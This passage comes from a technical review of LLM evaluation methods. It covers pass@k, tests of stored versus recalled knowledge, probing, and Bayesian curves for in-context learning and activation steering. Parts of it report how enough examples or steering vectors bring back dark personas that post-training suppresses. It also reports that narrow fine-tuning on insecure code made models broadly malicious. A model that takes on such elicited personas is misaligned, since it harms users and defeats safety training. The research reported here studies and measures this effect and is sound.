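The approximation may be partly to blame. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws from the same sharpened distribution 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons. Those comparisons used MATH-500 and other tests rather than AIME, so it is still unclear whether a better approximation would help with long competition problems.

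*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also combined the two models, using the trained model's choice wherever their most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model otherwise. About 4% of tokens came from the trained model, and the combination recovered 90.5% of that model's gain in pass@1 on AIME. With 256 samples, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either model alone, although its lead over the base model was within sampling error. The trained model's choices therefore helped find solutions even though its own pass@256 was no higher than the base model's. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove training created reasoning that the base model could never produce.

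### How often a model must succeed

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited samples. Training expands this boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. But, as Wu and colleagues point out, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer that the generation rules allow also has a positive probability. With unlimited samples, even a very weak model would eventually produce a correct proof, so training could never expand the boundary under this definition.

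Many experiments avoid this by accident. Yue and colleagues, for example, set top-p to 0.95, a common setting that removes the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. An answer that needs one of those tokens cannot appear, so changing the setting would change the boundary without changing the weights.

Wu and colleagues instead propose counting a problem as solvable only if the model's probability of success exceeds a minimum. The choice of minimum can reverse the conclusion. With a minimum of 1%, the base model in the two-problem test can solve both A and B, and training removed its ability to solve B. With a minimum of 10%, the base model can solve neither, and training added the ability to solve A. Reporting the success rate for each problem before and after training lets readers apply their own minimum.

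The reference condition should also specify the temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include at least one success. Reinforcement learning usually makes answers less varied, so a single temperature may suit one model better than the other. Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their next-token choices were about as uncertain as the base model's. This improved the trained models' results slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher.

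A rare success is useful in practice only if someone can recognise it. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker that picks out the correct sample. For one version of Codex, at least one of 100 samples passed the tests on 77.5% of programming problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which does not require the tests, solved 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% solved with a single sample. A programmer with good automatic tests could use a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, if the amount of computing is acceptable, but someone asking for medical advice would have no way to tell which of the 1,000 answers was right.

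## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model fails to state

Suppose a model doesn't name Bobby Paterson when asked which bassist formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. A benchmark that asks one question per fact marks the answer wrong whether the weights lack the fact or the question fails to elicit it.

### Ten questions about one fact

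Calderon and colleagues therefore ask ten questions about each fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Two questions test encoding, meaning whether the weights store the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the answer ("along with bassist") and continues it. In the other, it receives the same text with the final sentence turned into a question. Four questions test recall, and for these the model doesn't receive the article's text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday wording. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

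The model responds to each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model marks the responses. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

The formula excludes refusals and partly correct answers. A model that answers correctly twice and declines six times gets a grade of 1, so its refusals don't count as missing knowledge.

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers test encoding only with reasoning off, and recall with reasoning both off and on. The combinations give five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for three of the 13 models:

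| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

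Invented results for the fact about Paterson show how the profiles are assigned. The model completes the article's sentence correctly seven times out of eight, so it encodes the fact. With reasoning off, it answers the two direct questions correctly six and five times out of eight, but the two reverse questions only four and two times. Four out of eight is a grade of 0.5, which isn't above the threshold, so both reverse questions fail and the fact doesn't count as known. With reasoning on, the model answers every question correctly at least five times, so the profile is recall with thinking. If one reverse question had stayed at four, the profile would have been recall failure.

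### What the models stored and what they recalled

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall without reasoning about 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%.) In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled, compared with no more than about 20% of those not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

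Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily recall a larger share of them. The share of facts encoded rises from 14% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 76% in the one with 27 billion. Recall failures also rise, from 13% to 32%.

Recall was worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Reasoning narrowed this recall gap from 21 points to 12.5.

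Reverse questions were also harder for most models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and reasoning cut the difference from 9 points to 2. On the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it backwards. But a model that sees four bands could answer without having stored the reverse link, by recalling each band's bassist, which is the direction it learned, and picking the band whose bassist is Paterson.

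Reasoning might also help just by making answers more varied, so that more of them are right by luck. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting the questions a model gets right almost every time. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning raised that number too, which extra variety could not do. Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, became less consistent when prompted to write out their steps. The benefit therefore seems to depend on training as well as on the extra tokens, although the models also differ in other ways. *Thinking to Recall*, another 2026 paper, which Calderon and colleagues cite, identifies two mechanisms: the extra tokens provide more computation, and related facts the model writes first make the answer easier to retrieve.

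The recovery figures count gains but not losses. Some facts that a model knows with reasoning off become unknown with it on, so the net inference-time contribution is smaller than the profiles suggest. A second run with reasoning off would show how many facts change profile by chance.

### How the scoring rules widen the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. These different thresholds would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge even if the article's text made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. GPT-5's figures, 95% and 62%, are similar.

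The rules can also produce the pattern seen for rare facts, a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall. If the model had a 95% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, it would count as encoding 99.8% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, but as knowing only 81% and 41%. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that rare facts are especially hard to recall. These figures assume that passes are independent. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which makes the effect smaller.

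The reverse questions account for much of the shortfall. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts under the four-question rule, but only 17% on the two direct questions. The fairest comparison would be between the second encoding question and the direct question it repeats, because the only difference between them is that the encoding question comes after the article's text.

Calderon and colleagues varied the threshold. Even at 0.99, which allows no incorrect responses, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts, so passing the encoding questions by luck can't explain the high rates. At every threshold they tried, more than 10% of facts were known only with reasoning. These checks keep the "at least one" and "all" rules, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from those rules.

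A second marker, based on GPT-5, agreed with the Gemini-based one on 98.2% of a sample of responses. None of 104 tests found a significant difference between the article's wording and everyday wording, so neither is likely to be harder overall. But a model could still answer correctly about different facts under each wording, and the four-question rule would count all of those facts as unknown.

### Guesses from context and well-covered facts

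The article's text might let a model guess an answer it hasn't stored. The encoding questions supply about 116 words on average, and the researchers chose answers for which the text leaves only one possibility. They tried to exclude easy guesses with instructions that rule out, for instance, "South Africa" as the end of a sentence that has just mentioned Johannesburg. Only 36% of the candidate answers passed three further checks by a language model.

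These precautions reduce guessing but don't measure it. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on 14% of the facts, so a model that small can guess at most that many, but a stronger model may guess better. One could estimate the guess rate by running the same test on events that happened after a model's training data ends, since any passes would have to be guesses.

The choice of Wikipedia also raises the encoding rates, because developers are likely to include it in their training data and even the least-viewed fifth of pages in the sample cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other sources. Encoding failures could easily outnumber recall failures for a company's internal records or the history of a village.

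### Scoring answers from activations

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts inside the model instead. They collected many candidate answers to each question, scored them, and measured the model's knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. An analyst can compute this share from the model's outputs and from its activations, then compare the two. Three of the researchers also worked on WikiProfile, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

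One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two candidate answers are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma 2 would write it ranks the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer is correct and scoring it by the probability of "True" ranks five pairs correctly. A probe on the model's activations ranks all eight correctly.

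The full test put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't learn the test answers. For every model and every kind of question, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best of three output-based scores. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

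On 7.2% of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. So even repeated sampling can miss information that a probe finds in the activations. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers also added the true answer wherever the model hadn't produced it, but this requires already knowing the answer.

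Ranking an answer first takes less knowledge than producing it. A model that knows only that the B58 is a bus can rule out BMW's engine division as an answer. The result also depends on the probe responding to truth rather than to some other property of the answers. The researchers define knowledge as hidden only if no output-based score does as well as the internal one. They tried three such scores, and asking the model to judge an answer worked much better than the other two, so a better prompt might bring output-based scores closer to the internal one. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may state apparently hidden facts in the right context.

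### Planted biographies

Unlike those two studies, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) controlled the models' training data. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as birth date, university and employer, in six sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Since the people were invented, the model could only have learned the answers to the test questions from the biographies.

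When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could predict the first token of each detail from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name, at 33%. A larger model and more than 1,000 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%.

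Probes suggest that the model trained on one biography per person had tied the employer to the earlier sentences and not to the name, so it couldn't retrieve the employer from a question that gave only the name. A probe at the first position after the name could hardly predict the employer. Probe accuracy was still about 2% one sentence before the employer appeared, then jumped to nearly 100% at the word just before it. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict nearly every detail from the first position.

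The two models learned the same facts and answered the same questions, so the 87-point difference is a training-time contribution. Yet both models would probably pass an encoding test like WikiProfile's, because that test supplies the preceding sentences. A recall failure can therefore come from pretraining, and later fine-tuning may not repair it. Reasoning might help if the model first recited the biography to recover the sentences that lead to the employer, but the fine-tuning here taught the models to answer at once.

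Including questions and answers in pretraining also worked. When the pretraining data contained one biography per person and questions about half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Including varied biographies for only some people also improved answers about the rest. This may partly explain why large models, which see popular subjects described in many ways, can answer questions about less popular ones.

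Allen-Zhu and Li later found similar results with 20 million invented people and a billion-parameter model. They also report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed the finding on Llama-7B, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for a model to learn the facts rather than just memorise the text. Rare facts on the web probably appear in fewer wordings, which would fit WikiProfile's results, but page views don't directly measure how varied the wording is.

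### Grammar from probabilities and from questions

Whether a model seems to know grammar also depends on the test. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in a pair differ by one inflection, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". In the probability test, the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the question test, the model is given both sentences and answers 1 or 2 to indicate which is grammatical. Guessing gives 50% on either test.

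| Largest model in each family | Probability test | Question test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six base models | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Average of six post-trained models | 78.3% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 80.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 76.1% | 82.3% |

On the question test alone, the Llama base model would seem to know almost no grammar, though part of its difficulty may be with following the instruction. But the post-trained Gemma model did better on the question test than on the sentence-probability test. This result is hard to reconcile with the proposal, described earlier, that sentence probabilities measure competence and prompted answers measure performance, because performance shouldn't exceed competence. An analyst who wants to know whether a model has the knowledge can use both tests and treat a clear success on either as evidence that it does.

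Chen and Jumelet call the drop in probability scores after post-training an "alignment tax", which averages 3.5 points for these models. The drop isn't purely a training-time contribution, because the response conditions changed along with the weights. They scored the base models on plain sentences and the post-trained models on sentences inside a chat format. Scoring the post-trained models on plain sentences as well would separate the two effects. In another comparison, which held the weights fixed, putting a short sentence in the target language before each pair raised the average by about 2 points for both base and post-trained models.

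Such a comparison can reveal little hidden knowledge when models score low on the probability test. In the languages with the least text on the web, post-trained models averaged 62.5% on that test. Even if they scored no better than chance (50%) on the question test, the gap would be only 12.5 points.

### No cases in 300 responses

Some evidence for unexpressed knowledge comes from models that never produce something they evidently could. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) tested whether three commercial models would produce "non-causal" solutions, in which a problem goes away through something such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. Shigemura gave each model ten scenarios, such as a missed deadline or a quarrel, five times as a request for a story and five times as a request for advice. None of the 300 responses contained a non-causal solution. When Shigemura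 asked the models outright for examples, they supplied them in 80–87% of trials.

The paper reports no cases in 300 responses, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 1.2% on the true rate. If the true rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1.2%, this is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. A rate of 5% would almost certainly have produced at least one case, but a rate of 0.5% would have produced none about 22% of the time, so the data are compatible with it. At that rate, a million such responses would include about 5,000 cases.

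The limit also assumes 300 independent observations, but there were only 20 prompts. If each model always treated a given prompt the same way, the five repetitions would add no information, leaving 60 observations and an upper limit of about 6%. If the three models also behaved alike, there would be 20 observations and a limit of 17%. The correct limit is probably between 1.2% and 17%. It applies only to prompts like these, and Shigemura acknowledges that a request that explicitly allowed magic might give a very different rate.

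Classification errors could also raise the upper limit on the true rate. Shigemura classified every response alone and counted doubtful cases as causal. If this process missed half of the real cases, that limit would double to about 2.4%.

Shigemura says the result is consistent with alignment training suppressing this kind of content. But a confidence limit can't show suppression without a rate to compare it with. Stories about deadlines and quarrels in the training data may also rarely end in divine intervention. If so, a model that imitated the data would produce few or no such endings. A model's ability to list examples on request doesn't show how often it would use them in a story without alignment training. Giving the same prompts to matching base models, in a format they can follow, would show whether post-training lowered the rate. If the base models also produced none in 300, there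 would be no evidence of suppression.

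## Fitting how behaviour changes with examples in the prompt

A behaviour that a language model almost never shows can become common once the prompt contains examples of it. Suppose a model has to label sentences from financial news as positive or negative, and every example in the prompt has the wrong label. The model still gives the usual labels after a few examples, but starts to swap them once there are enough. An analyst can measure how often the model swaps labels with different numbers of examples, fit a curve, and estimate both the model's initial tendency to swap them and the effect of the examples.

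### The log-odds curve

Many researchers describe learning from examples in the prompt as Bayesian. In their account, training leaves the model with a prior probability for each task or persona (a character with particular traits) that a text might involve. The examples are evidence that raises the probability of the tasks and personas that fit them.

Call the target task c, and everything else the model might do c′. Bayes' rule gives the probability of c after a prompt x:

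p(c | x) = p(c) p(x | c) / [p(c) p(x | c) + p(c′) p(x | c′)]

This equals σ(log-odds), where σ is the same function as in the formula for choices between two options, and

log-odds = log[p(c)/p(c′)] + log[p(x | c)/p(x | c′)]

The first term is the prior, b, which doesn't depend on the examples. The second is the evidence.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turn this into a curve by making assumptions about the evidence. They assume that an example counts against a task only if its label conflicts with that task. If all N examples show the target behaviour, each one counts against c′ and none against c, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. In practice, further examples have less and less effect, so they let the nth example contribute A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, in line with earlier findings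 on how a model's surprisal falls from one example to the next. The N contributions sum to approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). With α = 0.5, this formula adds γ to the log-odds for the first example and only about 0.13γ for the sixteenth. Bayes' rule doesn't require this discount, since an ideal learner that treated the examples as independent would have α = 0.

Bigelow and colleagues also include activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it responds. If m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit of strength, the full curve is

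log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The probability of the behaviour is σ(log-odds). (Equation 5 in the paper has minus signs in front of the prior and the evidence, which would make the behaviour rarer as matching examples accumulate. The signs here follow its Equations 3 and 9.) The behaviour reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, so the number of examples at the crossover is

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

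### Three models with different crossovers

The table shows three invented models with α = 0.5 and no steering.

| | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4, γ = 1 | 1.8% | 50% | 88% | 98% | N = 16 |
| b = −6, γ = 1 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | N = 36 |
| b = −4, γ = 0.5 | 1.8% | 12% | 27% | 50% | N = 64 |

In the first row, the log-odds are −4 + √N, which is zero (a 50% probability) at N = 16. Without examples, the model in the third row shows the behaviour as rarely as the first, but it needs four times as many examples to reach 50%. A test without examples would not reveal this difference. A test with only 16 examples would not distinguish the models in the second and third rows, which both show the behaviour 12% of the time, the second because its prior is lower and the third because each example has less effect.

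Measurements at several numbers of examples separate b from the evidence, but γ and α are harder to tell apart. If α in the first model changes from 0.5 to 0.4 and γ from 1 to 0.76, the new curve still crosses 50% at 16 examples and never differs from the old one by more than about five percentage points. Slightly noisy data could therefore give quite different estimates of γ for the same model. The units of γ also depend on α, so comparing γ between models with different α has little meaning. It's safer to compare the total evidence, γN^(1−α), at a stated number of examples.

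### Why steering looks like a change in the prior

To make a steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. They multiplied the result by m and added it to the activations of one layer. If the model represents the persona along a single direction in that layer, this should change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified network, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor. The log-odds between any two tokens then change in proportion to the steering strength.

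A constant shift in the log-odds has the same effect as a different b. With a = 1, a model with b = −6 and steering of strength 2 behaves the same as an unsteered model with b = −4 at every number of examples. This is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as changing the prior, though the same equation would also describe a fixed amount of extra evidence. One can check from the data whether the shift is constant, because steering that made each example more persuasive would also change γ.

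The curve also predicts that examples and steering interact strongly in percentage points but not in log-odds. For the model with b = −4 and γ = 1, four examples alone raise the probability of the behaviour from 1.8% to 12%, and so does steering of strength 2 alone. Together they raise it to 50%, although each still adds 2 to the log-odds.

### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the curve mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained open model. They used five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. "Yes" matched the persona on half of the questions and "no" on the other half, so a general preference for "yes" couldn't produce the result. The researchers used the logits to compute the probability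 of the matching answer.

For each persona, they combined 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths, and averaged the measured probability for each combination over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples. They then fitted the four parameters (a, b, γ and α) to the 725 averages. To test the predictions, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted those averages from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The fit was about as good for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the predicted crossovers for Qwen were a little less accurate (a correlation of 0.91).

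The label-swapping task at the start of this section simplifies another of their tests, which used three labels (positive, neutral and negative). The model needed many more examples there than in the persona tests, and the held-out correlation was 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas the model already matched fairly often, such as one with an interest in science.

Reproducing 725 averages with four parameters is a good result, but a correlation of 0.98 is easier to achieve with this data than it sounds. The models adopted the personas after relatively few examples, so many of the averages are near 100%. Any curve that rises at about the right number of examples and then stays high will correlate strongly with such data. The held-out averages also came from steering strengths between or next to those used in the fit, so the test supports the a·m term more than it supports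 extrapolation in N. It doesn't show that an analyst could predict a model's behaviour with 128 examples from measurements with up to 16.

The curve also describes averages, not individual questions, as Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge. As with overall test scores, averaging can distort effects that add up in log-odds. Suppose b is −2 for half of the questions and −6 for the other half, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5 throughout. The average rate is 6.1% without examples (log-odds of −2.7) and 50% with 16 examples (log-odds of 0). Fitting these two averages with α fixed at 0.5 would give b = −2.7 and γ = 0.68, even though the average b is −4 and γ is 1 for every question. Fitting a separate b for each question, with shared γ and α, would avoid this.

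The linear effect holds only when steering is moderate. In the main results, steering strength stays between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. With much stronger steering, the linear effect disappears and answers drift towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The strength at which this happens differs between personas. On some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

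Finally, the derivation allows for only two possibilities, the target persona and everything else. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks the concepts a model represents as it reads a story, found that steering towards sadness also affected anger. A fitted value of *a* describes the vector's effect on the behaviour the analyst measured, but the same vector may have changed other behaviours.

### An earlier law with a ceiling

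Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already derived a different curve from Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of the next example after n examples of the same task:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the task that the examples come from, and ρ⁻ is the prior probability of the alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of such an example under that task and under the alternatives. K is the efficiency, which lets an example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update.

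The formula is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻. The log-odds of the two weights are

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + nK log(P⁺/P⁻)

so they start from the prior and grow by the same amount with each example. The curve of Bigelow and colleagues has diminishing returns instead. Theirs also approaches 100%, while this one levels off at P⁺. A model that has identified the task but can only do it correctly 80% of the time would have P⁺ = 0.8. On the curve without a ceiling, the same model would look as if it were still short of evidence.

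The prior also has a different meaning here than in the curve of Bigelow and colleagues, where b is the log-odds of the response without examples. If ρ⁺ = 0.018, P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.1 and K = 0.1, the response rate without examples is about 11%, far above the prior of 1.8%, because the alternatives also produce the response 10% of the time. The two weights become equal after about 18 examples.

Arora and colleagues checked the terms against a known answer by training small transformers on artificial text from five random generators. Each generator was used equally often, so its true prior was one in five. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. K was generally higher when each example was longer, as expected if longer examples carry more information. These results support the interpretation of the terms more strongly than a good fit alone would, at least for small models and artificial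 text.

The check also showed that too many parameters can make predictions worse. A version of the law with a separate probability for every pair of generators had 31 parameters instead of 16, and fitted the full curves slightly better. But when Arora and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the larger version's error was nearly four times as high. Many of its parameters describe how probable one generator's text is under another, and the curves give little direct information about those probabilities.

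### Fine-tuning and the prior

If post-training changed only the prior, ρ would move and the other terms would stay the same. Arora and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their small transformers on text from one of the five generators. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, which shifted abruptly towards that generator once the amount of data passed a threshold. Heavier fine-tuning also changed the per-example probabilities. In larger models the prior took more data to shift, but the per-example probabilities began to change at about the same amount of data in models of every size. The stage at which only the prior moves may therefore be shorter in larger models.

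They also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This changed more of the terms and lowered the per-example probabilities for all five generators, including the one it was supposed to favour. As training continued, every formula they tried fitted the curves less well.

For real models, Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both groups of researchers found that enough examples can bring back behaviour that post-training has made rare. Arora and colleagues conclude from the comparison that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior" over tasks and leaves the model's knowledge of them alone. The fitted values in their appendix don't fit this so neatly:

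| Persona test | K, base | K, post-trained | P⁺, base | P⁺, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover answers that match the persona and answers that match its opposite.)

After post-training, K fell by more than half on these tests and P⁺ rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1, so post-training changed more than the prior. Each example did not necessarily have less effect, because the evidence per example is K log(P⁺/P⁻), and a higher P⁺ can make up for a lower K. P⁺ may have risen partly just because the post-trained model follows the yes-or-no format more often.

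### Whether the model has to be Bayesian

An analyst could use either curve without believing that the model applies Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues compared their law with three formulas that have no Bayesian justification: a power law, a power law with limits at both ends, and a logistic curve in log n. On seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, relative to the average probability. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, although the logistic curve did significantly better than the Bayesian law. On the artificial text, the Bayesian law best predicted a whole curve from its first 5%, but the ordinary power law did slightly better on average from the first 10%. Arora and colleagues accept that the equally good fits leave open whether language models are Bayesian learners.

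More direct tests have produced evidence against the Bayesian hypothesis. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. The learner's current prediction must equal the prediction it expects, on average, to make after the next observation. Suppose a learner gives heads a probability of 60%. If another head would raise this to 65%, a tail must lower it to 52.5%, because 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 52.5 = 60. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments and consider the Bayesian hypothesis falsified.

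In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of flips of a biased coin and found that the models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule. Deviations came mainly from poorly calibrated priors rather than faulty updates. The flips also influenced the predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

*BayesBench* (2026) ran a similar test with 100 flips and also found problems with the updates. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, and larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. But the test asked the model to predict the next flip and treated the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian who started with no opinion would give heads a probability of 76/102, or about 75%. A model that represents the coin the same way could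 still reasonably answer "heads" nearly every time. The larger models' apparent overconfidence may therefore come partly from how they choose an answer rather than from how they weigh the evidence.

Even if these objections are right, a fitted b is still a useful description. It gives the log-odds of the behaviour without examples, and can predict how many examples will bring the behaviour's probability to 50%. But it wouldn't be evidence that the model holds a prior belief in any stronger sense.

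### Why the prior isn't simply the training-time contribution

Training shapes γ and α as well as b, because examples only have an effect if training has taught the model to use them. The term γN^(1−α) is therefore not a purely inference-time contribution. When Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, it began to match the personas after just a few examples, often fewer than the smaller models needed. The prompts were of the same kind, so this difference came from the weights.

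Post-training may also change γ. Narrow fine-tuning on harmful data can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A common explanation is that the training shifts the model towards darker personas, which would change b. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages the model's ability to keep personas apart, so that a persona described in the prompt influences its responses less. This would probably lower the fitted γ for examples of a persona.

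The evidence term can differ between tasks even when the weights are the same. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a list produced by stepping at random between neighbouring words. They measured the probability that the model's next word was a valid neighbour. They fitted the same curve as Bigelow and colleagues, with an added floor and ceiling, to prompts that mixed the two layouts. A version with separate evidence parameters for grid and ring fitted much better than one in which only the prior could differ.

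Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found a lower prior for the grid than for the ring, which they attribute to the grid's greater complexity (24 connections against 16). Two layouts are too few to support this explanation, because the grid and ring differ in other ways and any difference between two priors can be written as a penalty for complexity. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both infers the overall layout and copies recent transitions. If so, a fitted γ combines the two processes.

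The prior can change at inference, most clearly through steering. A persona instruction in the system prompt could have a similar effect if it shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every N. In a commercial model, b also includes the effect of any hidden prompt or steering. Even in an open model, b depends on the wording of the question and the chat format, so it describes the weights together with a reference prompt.

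Training can also count as evidence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as a character that a language model simulates. In its formal statement, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and each post-training example and then the conversation at run time update that distribution. On this account, b for a post-trained model is the base model's b plus the evidence from post-training. An analyst who starts from the base model therefore treats the post-training episodes as evidence, while one who starts from the assistant treats them as part of the prior.

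The prompt in a training example can also affect what the example is evidence of. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious when the training prompts were requests for ordinary code, but not when they were explicit requests for insecure code. In the Bayesian account, writing insecure code on request is little evidence of the writer's character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they don't claim that post-training only selects among existing personas, since it can also teach new skills.

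To find out what training changed, an analyst can fit the curve to the model before and after post-training, using the same questions, examples and format. Suppose post-training changes b from −1 to −4 and γ from 1 to 0.5, with α = 0.5 in both models:

| | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | −1 (27%) | 3 (95%) |
| After post-training | −4 (1.8%) | −2 (12%) |
| Effect of post-training on the log-odds | −3 | −5 |

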